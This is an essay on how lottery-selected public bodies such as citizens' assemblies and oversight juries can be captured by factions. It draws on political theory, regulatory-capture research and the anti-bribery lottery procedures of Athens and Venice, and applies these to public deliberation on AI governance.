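# How lottery-selected bodies get captured, and what that means for public deliberation on AI

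## What a lottery-selected body is and where it can be captured

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lot. Ancient Athens filled many offices this way. Since the 1980s governments have revived the practice through citizens' assemblies, which researchers also call "mini-publics". Their members are ordinary people, drawn by lot to resemble their community, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that designs and promotes assemblies.

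Lottery-selected bodies now deliberate on artificial intelligence too. Snohomish County in Washington State asked 40 residents drawn by lot how local government should use AI, and they approved 35 recommendations, the think tank New America reports in *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) call for a worldwide assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on the speed of AI development.

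Lottery selection is appealing partly because nobody knows in advance who will serve, so nobody can bribe or groom the members beforehand. But somebody still decides whose names can come up, what question the members must answer, and what they read and hear first. Those choices can make the result predictable even when the draw is fair.

If the public splits evenly on a proposal and organisers draw 40 people at random from everyone, supporters will hold an outright majority about 44 times in 100. If supporters are twice as likely as opponents to get onto the list organisers draw from, two-thirds of the list will favour the proposal, and an equally fair draw will give supporters a majority about 98 times in 100. An audit of the draw would find nothing wrong, because the bias is in the list. In Renaissance Florence, a vote called the scrutiny did this filtering by deciding which citizens' names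 went into the bags.

### From commission to reply

A government, company or foundation, called the commissioner, orders an assembly and usually pays for it. The commissioner picks the subject, sets the budget and promises some kind of answer. It then hires an outside organisation, the operator, to run the event. (A permanent assembly usually has its own staff, called the secretariat.) People from the commissioner and the operator form a project team. DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly* gives this team many of the early decisions, including the design, the selection criteria and the text of the invitation.

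The project team also chooses the oversight group, which is supposed to guarantee the assembly's independence by checking the design, the criteria and the speakers. The commissioner's own people therefore help choose who oversees the commissioner. To limit this influence, DemocracyNext recommends a university or another independent body for the role. The commissioner usually still sets the question. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens' assemblies*, argue that this early choice determines most of the later design.

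The draw has two rounds, which DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* sets out in detail. The operator first sends 2,000 to 30,000 invitations to people picked at random, and those who accept form the pool. A second lottery draws the final members, called the panel, from the pool. Quotas, which set a minimum or maximum number of seats for a group, keep the panel close to the population in gender, age, location and some measure of social position. Organisers sometimes also balance the panel by opinion on the question it will discuss.

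Several of these choices act as eligibility filters, meaning rules or judgements that decide whose names can come up. Organisers choose the register they invite people from, and DemocracyNext warns that voter lists are often a poor choice on their own. Organisers also exclude elected politicians. People who decline their invitations narrow the pool further, which can happen without anyone planning it.

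Before the panel meets, a content group of four to eight people prepares the briefing, meaning the documents and expert testimony that members receive before they decide. The group lists the speakers and compiles an information kit of 50 to 200 pages. The group includes academics, independent experts and civil society groups, and may include specialists from the commissioner. Panel members can ask for additional speakers, but only if they notice that someone is missing.

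The panel then meets for at least four days. Moderators from the operator's team lead it through learning, discussion and drafting. They decide who speaks next, when a topic has had enough time, and how to condense an hour of talk into a line on a flip chart. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* advises organisers to show draft recommendations to the commissioner and other interested parties, who may comment on the drafts' clarity, while the members decide the final text.

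Each recommendation needs the support of 75 to 80 per cent of members, which is a real defence against a mild filter. In the example above, supporters with two-thirds of the list would take 30 or more of the 40 seats only about 17 times in 100. Whoever built the filter would usually still have to win over some opponents, and the briefing and the moderation are the obvious places to try. But the high threshold also helps a faction that only wants to block a recommendation, because 11 votes out of 40 are enough to do so.

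The commissioner's reply comes last. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends that the commissioner publish a response giving reasons for each rejection, a progress report after three months, and further reports every six months. The commissioner is then reporting on its own conduct after the members have gone home.

Actual practice is looser than this guidance. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, studied the permanent assembly of Belgium's German-speaking region and found that its daily work left more room for steering than its designers had intended.

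### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when a powerful faction intentionally steers a public body's results to benefit itself and harm the public. The idea comes from the study of regulatory agencies. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Junius applies a related definition to assemblies and distinguishes three parties: the public, whom the body ought to serve; the office holders, who do its work; and an outside faction that tries to influence the office holders.

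The office holders in an assembly include the members, the operator, the moderators and whoever picks the experts. The commissioner is harder to classify. A farm lobby may target a ministry that commissions an assembly on farming, but a company that commissions an assembly on its own product has a stake in the answer and may itself be the faction trying to capture the assembly.

Scholars disagree about whether bribery counts as capture. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, excludes bribes and threats from the definition and classes them as corruption. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses "capture" and "corruption" interchangeably for the ways wealthy and powerful actors shape policy to their advantage. The broader usage suits assemblies better because republics adopted selection by lot partly to stop bribery and factional rigging. A definition that excluded bribery would leave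 out some of the capture that selection by lot is most likely to prevent.

Much influence doesn't count as capture, even under the broad definition. Elstub and Khoban point out that organisers control who takes part to get a diverse panel, and use moderators to help people listen to one another. An industry speaker who persuades the panel by arguing openly, with equal time for opponents, has influenced it legitimately. Honest mistakes don't count as capture either. Organisers may word a question badly or overlook a witness. Officials may misread a recommendation, and Junius notes that proposals can fail this way without any ill will.

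Window dressing is a separate abuse, in which a commissioner that has already decided holds an assembly to make the decision look public. It has no need to steer the members, because their conclusions won't affect the decision. Window dressing is harder to distinguish from capture when the commissioner adopts the recommendations that suit it and drops the rest, which researchers call cherry-picking. This is capture if a faction arranged which recommendations were adopted for its own benefit, but probably not if an overstretched ministry took the three cheapest proposals.

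Much therefore hangs on intent, which is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture for three things:

- an account of the public interest that others could refute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the faction;
- deliberate action by the faction, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

The fact that a decision benefits an interest group is weak evidence of capture, because almost any decision benefits somebody and the benefit could also come from coincidence or error. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the federal railroad commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture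 itself.

Capture is even harder to prove in an assembly. Engstrom (2013) observes that every claim of capture rests on a difficult counterfactual, because the accuser needs some idea of what the public interest required. Commissioners often convene an assembly because nobody knows what an informed public would want, and in those cases there is no independent answer to compare with the panel's. The nearest substitute would be a second panel given the same question and a different briefing, which would roughly double the cost.

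Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public still benefits from the regulation on balance, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. By that measure, an assembly given a slanted briefing might be only weakly captured and still worth holding.

### The five capture routes

Junius sorts the threats by whether they occur before, during or after the meetings. Sorting them by the kind of discretion involved gives five routes to capture. The examples below are invented, and in each one an AI company has commissioned an assembly on how its model should behave.

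| Route | What a faction can steer | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Whose names can come up | The company invites only paying subscribers, most of whom want the model to refuse fewer requests. |
| Agenda | The question and the options | Members may decide how the model words a refusal, but not which requests it refuses. |
| Briefing | Documents and speakers | A consultant on the company's payroll picks the speakers and leaves out everyone who studies harm to users. |
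| Moderation | Who speaks, and what goes into the record | The company sets its summarising software to drop calls for outside audits as off topic. |
| Uptake | What happens to the recommendations | The company adopts a friendlier tone, shelves the limits on persuasion, and announces that it has followed the public. |

None of these would be capture without the intent and the harm to the public. A company might, for example, invite its subscribers simply because it has their addresses.

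Junius's scheme omits eligibility. The omission is understandable for a modern assembly that draws its invitations from a population register, but Florence is a reason to include it. Junius also lists a danger missing from the table, that a faction may approach members directly once their names are drawn. DemocracyNext's principles call for members' privacy, partly to keep bribes and lobbyists away, and allow organisers to publish names only after the process ends and with the members' consent.

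### Surveys, deliberative polls and open consultations

Assemblies are one of several ways to ask the public about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* traces AI companies' funding of research on democracy partly to the theory of mini-publics, and the companies have also used surveys, deliberative polls and open online consultations. These methods differ in how they can be captured.

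A representative survey asks a sample that mirrors the population what it thinks now. Respondents never meet and usually get little or no briefing, so there is no discussion to moderate and there are few documents to slant, which gives whoever writes the questions even more power. Polls also give only broad indicators of how people judge competing proposals for regulating AI, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

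The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which starts with a survey of a random sample. The participants then read balanced documents, talk in small groups and question experts before answering the same questions again. The result is their informed answers and how far those answers moved. All five routes to capture remain, but the agenda matters more than in an assembly, because participants draft nothing and cannot add options to the questionnaire. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* likewise separates processes that produce informed recommendations from those that collect citizens' opinions.

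An open online consultation takes anyone who turns up, so it lacks the protection a random draw gives. A campaign can send its supporters and a company its staff, and the totals are not reliable evidence of what everybody else thinks. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract a lot of engagement but deliver little real influence unless an institution has committed itself to act. DemocracyNext suggests running open calls or surveys before an assembly and giving the assembly's members the results. That is sensible, but the members' briefing can then include results from a consultation that one faction has flooded.

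### What each kind of evidence can show

No one kind of evidence is likely to meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's demands. Theory can show who would have the motive and opportunity to steer an assembly, but not how often anyone does. Historical records are better evidence of motive, because lists of office holders and private letters sometimes survive long after anyone has a reason to hide them. But the old republics used lotteries to fill offices with real power, while most modern assemblies only advise, so the records are a weaker guide to assemblies today.

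Recruitment data show how far a panel differs from the population, but they can't distinguish a planned skew from one that arose because some people are more willing to give up their weekends. Experiments come closest to showing what an assembly would have concluded without steering, because researchers can randomly assign moderators or briefings and compare the results. But since the researchers do the steering themselves, an experiment shows what steering could achieve, not whether any commissioner has tried it. Case studies follow a real question from commission to reply, but usually have no unsteered assembly for comparison.

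Interviews can uncover conversations that left no record, but the people interviewed may overstate capture or overlook it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) compares how interest groups judged 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups that didn't get the outcome they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when all the groups used the same definition. Assembly members may instead overlook capture. Most of the members Junius interviewed had never considered that a moderator might be corrupt until he raised it, so a lack of complaints from members is weak evidence that no capture occurred.

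## Theoretical arguments on whether lotteries make capture harder or easier

Political theorists argue mainly about legislatures chosen by lottery, which would have more power than today's assemblies. These legislatures would either sit beside an elected chamber or replace elections altogether, an arrangement theorists call lottocracy. They are demanding cases because a faction has more to gain from capturing a body that makes law than one that only advises.

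### No campaign, short service, equal members

Politicians need money to win elections, and donors may expect something in return. Randomly selected members have no campaign to pay for. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh, who has proposed replacing Canada's Senate with a randomly selected assembly, is among those who expect this to weaken the influence of wealth. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, Zakaras proposes replacing the US Senate and its state counterparts with citizens' chambers that could approve or veto bills but not write them. Zakaras argues that letting members stand for re-election would give them financial backers to please.

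Choosing members by lottery removes the influence of campaign money, but not of money in general. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, expect wealthy groups to change their methods. An energy company could try to shape public opinion on climate change before the draw, so that whoever is selected already favours its position. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who favours lottocracy, replies that advertising can make voters like a candidate but gives little guidance on the details of a bill. His reply seems right for technical bills, but less so for a broad question such as whether to tax carbon. Learning about an issue may make members less influenced by such campaigns. Zakaras cites Larry Bartels's finding that Americans who knew more about the Bush tax cuts were more likely to oppose them. However, this is only a correlation,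 and what members learn depends on the briefing they get.

Short service is supposed to leave a faction too little time to identify members of the body and win them over. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, argue that a lottery needs to be paired with short terms, because ancient Athens and modern assemblies both combined random selection with rapid rotation and a limited task. They propose a body of 6,000 people, replaced every year or two. A second lottery would assign some of them to assemblies of 150 to 300, each dealing with one issue.

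A hypothetical example shows what the second lottery adds. Suppose an assembly has 200 seats, each vote costs $100,000 to buy, and nobody would support the faction for free. Before members are assigned to assemblies, the faction would have to buy more than half of all 6,000 to be reasonably sure of a majority, which would cost over $300 million. After the assignment, it would need to buy only 101 members, for about $10 million. The protection therefore lasts only until members learn their assignment, and these assemblies could then meet for as many as 25 days.

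Members also start out equal, so a faction has no party leader to win over, but they may not stay equal. In *Legislature by Lot*, Gastil and Wright propose a randomly selected chamber alongside an elected one. Its members would serve for at least two years, and those already on a committee could keep their seats on it. Owen and Smith expect a few members to accumulate the important posts and become targets for lobbyists. Elected legislators at least belong to parties, which limit what any one legislator can do for a lobbyist, and rival parties are eager to expose misconduct.

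### Nobody to vote them out

Elections give politicians a reason to resist capture as well as a reason to accept it. Landa and Pevnick assume that officials respond to incentives and that elected ones badly want to keep their seats. Voters can therefore punish a politician who serves donors too openly. Randomly selected members lose their seats whatever they do, so they have what Landa and Pevnick call "a much freer hand" to sell their influence.

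A trade group can buy votes without offering a bribe or even talking to the body's members. If it is known for giving good jobs to former members who helped it, current members can work out for themselves what helping is worth. The group rewards only those who helped, and only after the vote, so drawing members from a pool of 6,000 offers little protection.

Members' resemblance to the public doesn't help much either. If a law costs each of 10 million adults $10, the public loses $100 million, but a member who votes for it loses only $10 and may gain a job. Landa and Pevnick also cite evidence from Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni that people without accountability vote more selfishly as their own vote becomes more likely to decide the outcome.

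Zakaras replies that elected politicians in their final term are in the same position. Zakaras would also pay members about twice the median household income, open their finances to public inspection for several years, and bar them from political office for five years after their term. But the bar doesn't cover jobs in industry, the rewards that worry Landa and Pevnick. Financial inspection would cover those jobs, although Zakaras concedes that it might discourage some people from serving. Landa and Pevnick likewise argue that penalties harsh enough to deter corruption would also deter cautious people from accepting a seat, so the panel would no longer resemble the public. Compulsory service would fix that, but they think it would restrict freedom too much.

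A secret ballot might do more, because the trade group couldn't tell which members had voted its way and earned a job. Owen and Smith object that secrecy also makes members less accountable to one another and to the public. A group could also get around secrecy by rewarding every member when the vote goes its way, though this would cost more.

Supporters of lotteries also point out that elections haven't stopped politicians from taking such jobs. Club Troppo's *Citizens' chambers* (2018), an essay on an Australian blog, notes that former politicians are especially useful as lobbyists because they know their old colleagues. This is a fair answer to the claim that elections prevent capture, but Landa and Pevnick conclude only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that lotteries would do better. They admit that the comparison is theoretical, since no lottocracy exists to study. They also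 compare well-designed versions of both systems, which may make elections look better than they are in practice.

### Blind deference

In *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), the philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection about accountability. She argues that giving randomly selected bodies binding power would force everyone else into "blind deference". A few people would study the question and decide, while the rest could neither remove them nor shape the agenda. She also doubts that the results would be better, because a law requiring vaccination or masks achieves little unless people comply, and persuading 100 members doesn't persuade the millions who missed the discussion.

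Lafont's argument is mainly about legitimacy, and it would hold even if every member were honest. It is relevant to capture because people who haven't followed the members' reasoning will find it hard to notice when a faction has distorted it.

Defenders of binding assemblies reply that members are ordinary people who will soon live under their own decisions. The $10 law shows how weak that restraint can be. Hélène Landemore reports that 65 per cent of the members of France's citizens' convention said they did not speak only for themselves, which is an encouraging sign of duty, but self-reported. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that accountability can also mean explaining a decision to the public, without the threat of punishment. Explanation answers part of Lafont's objection, since it gives outsiders reasons they can accept or dispute. It is less useful against capture unless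 outsiders can check those reasons, because a captured panel could publish a convincing report.

The objection is also weaker when the assembly has less power, since nobody has to defer to a body that only advises. Lafont supports assemblies that help the wider public form its opinions.

### Why good discussion needs people with power over it

New members know little about most of the subjects they will decide. According to *Umbers* (2019), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, Umbers (2018) doubts in *Against Lottocracy* that lotteries would improve policy, partly because inexperienced members would be easy to lobby. Landa and Pevnick worry as much about civil servants, because members would depend on them for basic facts and officials who disliked a decision could delay it until the next group arrived.

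Longer terms would let members learn enough to challenge the officials, but would also give lobbyists more time to influence them. Landa and Pevnick conclude that designers must trade one kind of capture against another. Miller, Nicholson-Crotty and Nicholson-Crotty found in 2011 that shorter term limits in the lower chambers of US state legislatures moved power from legislators to organised interest groups. This is some evidence that short terms are dangerous, but those legislators had still won elections, so they are only loosely comparable to members chosen by lottery.

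Landa and Pevnick see a similar trade-off in how much power a body has. A body with little power isn't worth capturing, but it also can't do much about a captured legislature. For example, an elected chamber facing a citizens' veto could offer bills only slightly better than existing law, which the citizens would have little reason to refuse. Landa and Pevnick therefore prefer assemblies whose findings the public treats only as useful evidence. They even see a drawback in making an assembly more trustworthy, since the more readily people defer to it, the more a faction gains by corrupting it.

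Organisers can't prevent capture by removing the staff. Owen and Smith expect the more powerful and privileged members to dominate if there are no trained moderators. Members without a briefing would rely on what they already believed, including anything they had learned from advertising. Moderators and briefings make a discussion fair and informed, but they also give somebody power over it, as Junius found in the Belgian assembly, which only advises.

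Owen and Smith would have a central organisation, independent of government, draw moderators by lot for each session and appoint a board to oversee the briefing and the choice of experts. They admit that technocrats or business interests might capture the organisation, but think random assignment would reduce the risk. It seems to reduce the risk of capturing moderators, since a faction couldn't know which one to approach, but it does much less to protect the organisation, which would appoint the board for every session.

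### Bagg's case for narrow oversight

Bagg accepts much of this criticism but blames the task of lawmaking. Lawmaking has no fixed subject, and money spent on hospitals can't also go to schools, so nobody can judge a health bill properly without knowing about much else. Bagg thinks even gifted people would need years of training to judge independently. The trainers could steer them, and members who stayed long enough to finish would start to form factions and build careers, as politicians do.

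Guerrero's solution is to give each randomly selected legislature a single subject. Bagg replies that someone would still have to divide up the subjects and the money, probably out of public view. Bagg prefers Zakaras's chamber on this point because elected parties would argue over the agenda in public, but its members would still have to judge whole policies in many fields.

Bagg would instead use lotteries for oversight, at points where officials might favour a private interest. The main proposal is a citizen oversight jury. Service would be compulsory, as it is for criminal juries, and would last a few days or at most a few weeks. Jurors would answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured the companies at the public's expense. The law would define the public interest at stake and the standard of proof. Opposing advocates would supply most of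 the information. An outside group could request a review, or the law could require one for every defence contract above a certain value. If the jury found capture, it could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators, depending on its legal powers.

Bagg gives three reasons to expect a jury chosen by lottery to be more independent than a regulator. Nobody can influence who sits on it, its members have no career in the field to protect, and they don't share the political class's habits of mind. A small jury can have these advantages even if it isn't a representative sample of the public. Jurors also don't need to know which policy is best. For example, they may not know which kind of auction for broadcasting rights would raise the most money, but they can see that bribing the auctioneer is wrong.

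Bagg says ordinary people don't face the lure of a later job in industry, while Landa and Pevnick think it would tempt them strongly. Both are probably right, Bagg about short juries and Landa and Pevnick about legislatures with longer terms. A telecoms company that hires a former regulator can say it wants the expertise, but it would struggle to explain hiring a bus driver who had spent one week on a jury and voted for its merger. After two years in a legislature, the bus driver would have contacts and knowledge worth paying for, and the job would look normal.

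Oversight juries also have weaknesses. Bagg worries most that adding another body able to block decisions would protect the status quo. A legislature could also write biased rules for the jury, though Bagg notes that it could do the same to any watchdog. Unequal advocates may be a bigger problem than Bagg allows, since a defence contractor can usually afford better lawyers than its challengers can. Bagg mentions repaying challengers who win, but they would still need the money upfront.

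### Replies from supporters of lawmaking assemblies

Guerrero and Landemore want randomly selected citizens to replace elected legislators. According to Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), Guerrero's reasons are that policy is now too complex for voters to hold politicians to account and that powerful interests capture elections too easily. If he is right, oversight juries leave captured politicians to write the law. In reply to Umbers, Equality by Lot calls the benefits of elections "essentially symbolic" because they don't turn popular interests into policy.

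This reply exposes a gap in Bagg's main proposal. A jury can review a decision that officials have made, but an industry may gain most when nobody proposes a law that would restrict it. Owen and Smith agree that elites control the agenda too easily, but they doubt that a randomly selected legislature would help, because they found no example, ancient or modern, of such a body setting an agenda effectively. Zakaras offers a partial remedy, which is to let the citizens' chamber force a vote on bills that the elected chamber has not acted on.

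A supporter might also accept a greater risk of manipulation in return for greater benefits. Bagg answers that this misunderstands the risk. Dependence on staff would last as long as the legislature did and would keep reducing its benefits, unlike dangers that arise only while a reform is being introduced. The reasoning is sound, but whether the loss would outweigh the benefits depends on their size, and Bagg offers no measurements of either.

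### Writing an AI model's values or checking a promise

Suppose an AI company asks 40 randomly selected people to write, from scratch, the values its chatbot should follow. If the company wanted an undemanding document, it could push for one at any of three stages without lying. Before members can vote, someone has to decide whether the document will cover politics or medical advice, and whether it will consist of firm rules or general aims. Members will also ask what the company can train a model to do, and the company's engineers will know most about that. Moderators will then merge hundreds of suggestions into a short list.

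Suppose an AI company has publicly promised to give outside testers 30 days with each new model before release, and a jury must decide whether it kept that promise for one model. The jurors need the date the testers got access, the release date, and some evidence of what the testers could do. One advocate can speak for the company and another for its accusers, and the hearing might take a day or two. The company could still hide its records, so the jury would need the power to demand them.

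But the company wrote the promise. If it had promised "appropriate" testing, the jurors would have to work out what that meant, and would depend on experts almost as heavily as the people drafting values do. They could only find that the company kept its word if it had promised testers three days and given them three days. Deciding how long testers should have is open-ended work, which leaves the room for steering that Bagg wants to avoid.

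## Historical records of Athens and Venice: lotteries designed against bribery

By the fourth century BC, the Athenians chose almost all their civilian officials by lot, and they redesigned the draws several times because people found ways to cheat.

Most of what historians know about the Athenian procedures comes from *The Athenian Constitution*, a work attributed to Aristotle. One of his pupils probably wrote it between 335 and 321 BC, according to Crochetière's *Democracy and the Lot* (2013). Crochetière sees little reason to doubt its description of the procedures, which the writer could watch for himself, but warns that the work gets some known facts wrong.

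### Filling the Council and the offices

The Council of 500 supervised officials and prepared business for the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens. Each of the ten tribes supplied 50 members, chosen by lot for a year. The reformer Cleisthenes had created each tribe by combining villages from the city, the coast and inland, which broke up older ties between neighbours and their noble patrons, as Demont (2010) explains in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*. The lot also filled several hundred other posts, mostly on boards of ten with one member from each tribe.

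Only volunteers entered the draw, so a candidate could improve his chances by reducing the number of rivals. Taylor (2007) notes in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, a study of Athenian elections and lotteries, that the orator Aeschines accused his rival Demosthenes of paying men from his own village not to stand for the Council. An enemy's accusation is weak evidence, but the method could have worked because each village had its own share of Council seats. Aristotle reports that some villages used to sell the offices they were supposed to fill by lot, and that the Athenians responded by moving those draws to the whole tribe. They left the Council seats with the villages.

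Term limits stopped anyone from turning an allotted office into a career. A man could sit on the Council at most twice in his life and hold any other allotted office only once. The Council's president, who kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries, served for one night and day.

A man chosen by lot had to pass the dokimasia, a hearing before the outgoing Council, a court or both, before he could take office. The examiner asked the nine archons, who were senior officials, about their parents and grandparents, family shrines and tombs, taxes, military service and how they treated their parents. None of these questions tested ability. The examiner then asked whether anyone wished to accuse the candidate, and put the matter to a vote. At first, if no accuser came forward, a single member voted for everyone. The Athenians later made every member vote, in case a dishonest candidate had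 got rid of his accusers.

The dokimasia let people reject candidates chosen by lot, and some tried to use it for political ends. Todd, in *The Athenian Procedure(s) of Dokimasia*, examines four surviving speeches by Lysias that probably come from such hearings. They say little about the official questions and concentrate on what the candidate did during the civil war of 404–403 BC. Scholars disagree about whether this was an abuse peculiar to the post-war years. Only a few rejections are on record, but the outgoing Council judged its successors, so a faction that dominated one Council had a chance to shape the next. A later right of appeal to the courts reduced that danger.

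At the end of the year every official submitted accounts to ten auditors and their assistants, whom the Athenians also chose by lot. An official convicted of taking bribes had to pay back ten times the amount. For three days after he passed the audit, anyone could still bring a charge against him. The Assembly voted ten times a year on whether officials were doing their jobs properly. These checks partly address Landa and Pevnick's worry about members who never face re-election, but an audit could do little about a favour the official received years later.

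### A day in court

Jurors faced no dokimasia, the scrutiny of officials before they took office, so the courts relied much more on the draw. Each year the Athenians enrolled 6,000 jurors, all volunteers over 30, and most courts had 500 members. According to Aristotle, the first man to bribe a jury was Anytus, a general who was tried for losing the fortress of Pylos and bought his acquittal. Aristotle was writing about 80 years after the trial, so the story is more reliable as evidence of Athenian beliefs than as a record of the trial.

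The courts at that time were easier to corrupt. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a conference paper, reconstructs their history partly from comedies. In the 420s BC groups of jurors apparently sat in the same court for long periods, so a briber knew where to find them. By about 390 BC each juror had a letter, and a draw decided which letters went to which court. Some jurors then acquired several tickets with different letters, which gave them a better chance of reaching a case where somebody was offering bribes. The Athenians responded by moving the draw to the marketplace and making jurors report to their own section. Comedies are a shaky basis for this much detail, but the reconstruction fits the elaborate system that Aristotle describes:

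1. Each juror arrived at his tribe's entrance with a ticket bearing his name, his father's name, his village and one of ten letters. He dropped it into the chest for his letter. An archon drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung up the others. Drawing a new helper each time meant that nobody could bribe a regular one to tamper with the tickets.
2. The helpers slotted the tickets into the kleroterion, a stone slab with columns of slots and a tube down one side. Each row held five tickets. The archon released black and white dice from the tube, one for each row. A white die selected all five jurors in the row, and a black one sent them home. Anyone who had bribed jurors the night before would have wasted much of the money.
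3. Each selected juror drew a counter marked with the letter of a court and showed it to the archon. This stopped a litigant from gathering friendly jurors in the court that would hear his case.
4. An attendant gave the juror a staff in his court's colour. A juror who tried to slip into a different court would be carrying the wrong colour.
5. Officials drew lots to match the presiding magistrates with the courts, so a litigant couldn't arrange for a friendly magistrate.
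6. The magistrate drew the names of five jurors. One ran the water clock that timed the speeches, and four counted the votes. A briber couldn't approach the timekeeper or the counters beforehand, because nobody knew who they would be.
7. After the speeches each juror received two bronze ballots, one pierced for the plaintiff and one solid for the defendant. He covered the ends with his fingers, dropped one into the urn that counted and threw the other away. A briber couldn't check how he had voted.

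The archaeologist Sterling Dow worked out from inscribed stone fragments that the kleroterion was a machine. Scholars had long thought it was a room.

The draws could make a verdict much more expensive to buy. Suppose a defendant expects 200 votes from a jury of 500 and needs 250, because a tie acquits him. If he knows who the jurors are, he can bribe 50 of those against him. If he has to pay before the draw and all 6,000 jurors turn up, he must bribe about 600 hostile jurors to expect 50 of them on his jury, and he will still fall short about half the time. Owen and Smith's second lottery works in the same way, but an Athenian jury heard and decided a public case on the day of the draw, so a briber who waited for the draw had only a few hours.

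The design is good evidence that the Athenians feared bribery but much weaker evidence that they prevented it, because nobody recorded how many juries were corrupt before and after the changes. Some of the layers look redundant, as *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* acknowledges. The secret ballot has not always stopped bribery either. Taylor notes that Roman candidates kept bribing voters after Rome adopted it for elections.

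### What the lot left open

All these draws started from a restricted list. Only men whose parents were both citizens could take part, which shut out women, slaves and resident foreigners. Villages voted on whether to enrol each young man at 18. Men who owed the state money couldn't serve as jurors. Athenian law included a charge of conspiring to register somebody falsely as a debtor, which suggests that people had tried it or that legislators expected them to.

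The list had once been much narrower. In the traditional account, the Athenians of the early sixth century BC drew their nine archons from 40 men whom the tribes had already selected. Demont argues that the lot suited aristocratic societies, and that it became democratic only as Athens drew from a wider group.

The lot also left a small group in control of the agenda, because the Assembly could vote only on matters the Council had considered first. Capturing the Council would therefore have been valuable, but a faction would have struggled to keep control because the Council's members changed every year and its president every day.

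Speakers were easier to bribe. Any citizen could address the Assembly or propose a decree, and a persuasive man could gain great influence without holding office. Taylor finds that Athenians often accused one another of taking bribes to speak, to propose decrees or to recommend a policy. Speakers chose themselves, so no lottery protected the Assembly from this. Modern assemblies have a similar weakness in how their members are briefed. Athenian speakers did at least come from all over the territory, judging by the home villages of men who proposed decrees.

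The Athenians also elected people to posts they thought needed expertise, such as general, military treasurer and manager of the public festival fund. Generals could serve any number of times, so there was more to gain from cultivating a general than a market inspector, who would leave after a year. The essayist Isocrates complained that although bribery was punishable by death, the Athenians elected the most blatant offenders as generals.

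### Where elected and allotted officials came from

Taylor tested whether the lot spread offices more widely than elections did. She compared where known officials came from with where citizens lived, which she estimated from each village's share of Council seats. Villages within about two hours' walk of the city held a quarter of the seats, so an even spread would give them about a quarter of the officials.

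| Position | How chosen | Known holders | From villages in or near the city | Expected with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Election | 111 | 41 | 28 |
| Council secretaries before 363 BC | Election | 63 | 24 | 16 |
| Council secretaries after 363 BC | Lot | 32 | 5 | 8 |
| Treasurers | Lot | 250 | 67 | 63 |
| Jurors | Lot | 73 | 17 | 18 |

The gap is larger than chance would normally produce for both elected groups, but not for the three allotted groups. Generals and treasurers both tended to be wealthy, so wealth alone probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Taylor suggests that citizens who lived near the city voted in greater numbers and favoured men they knew.

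The secretaries look like the best test because the Athenians switched the same office from election to lot. But elected secretaries came from within the Council and served for a tenth of a year, while those chosen by lot came from the whole citizen body and served for a full year. Either of these changes could have affected who came forward. The numbers are also small and cover only people whose names survive. A man inherited his official village from his father and didn't always live there. The data support Taylor's claim that the lot spread offices across the territory, but an even spread doesn't prove that the officials were harder to corrupt.

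Taylor finds hardly any evidence that Athenians bribed voters in elections for office. The clearer reports are of villages selling allotted offices and litigants bribing allotted juries. This probably doesn't mean that the lot encouraged bribery. Taylor thinks elections may not have been worth rigging, because the Assembly held so much power and it would have been difficult to bribe a large crowd to raise their hands for one candidate. Juries could impose heavy fines or death, so defendants had a strong reason to bribe them. But the Athenian record can't show that lotteries were less corrupt than elections, because it contains so little evidence of electoral corruption for comparison.

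### Ten rounds to choose a Doge

Venice used the lot to protect an election. In 1268 the republic adopted a new procedure for choosing its Doge, who was head of state for life, and kept it until the republic fell in 1797. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the ten rounds. Officials first drew 30 men from the Great Council, the assembly of Venetian nobles, and then cut the 30 to nine by a second draw. After that, votes and draws alternated:

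| Electors left after the draw | Whom they elected | Votes each choice needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A group of 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 12 of those 40 | A group of 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 9 of those 25 | A group of 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 11 of those 45 | A group of 41 | 9 of 11 |
| All 41, with no draw | The Doge | 25 of 41 |

In Venice, no family could have more than one member in any group, and a nominee's relatives couldn't vote. In the published version of the paper (2020), Molinari adds that the Venetians secluded the voters, and judges that the procedure was meant to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate.

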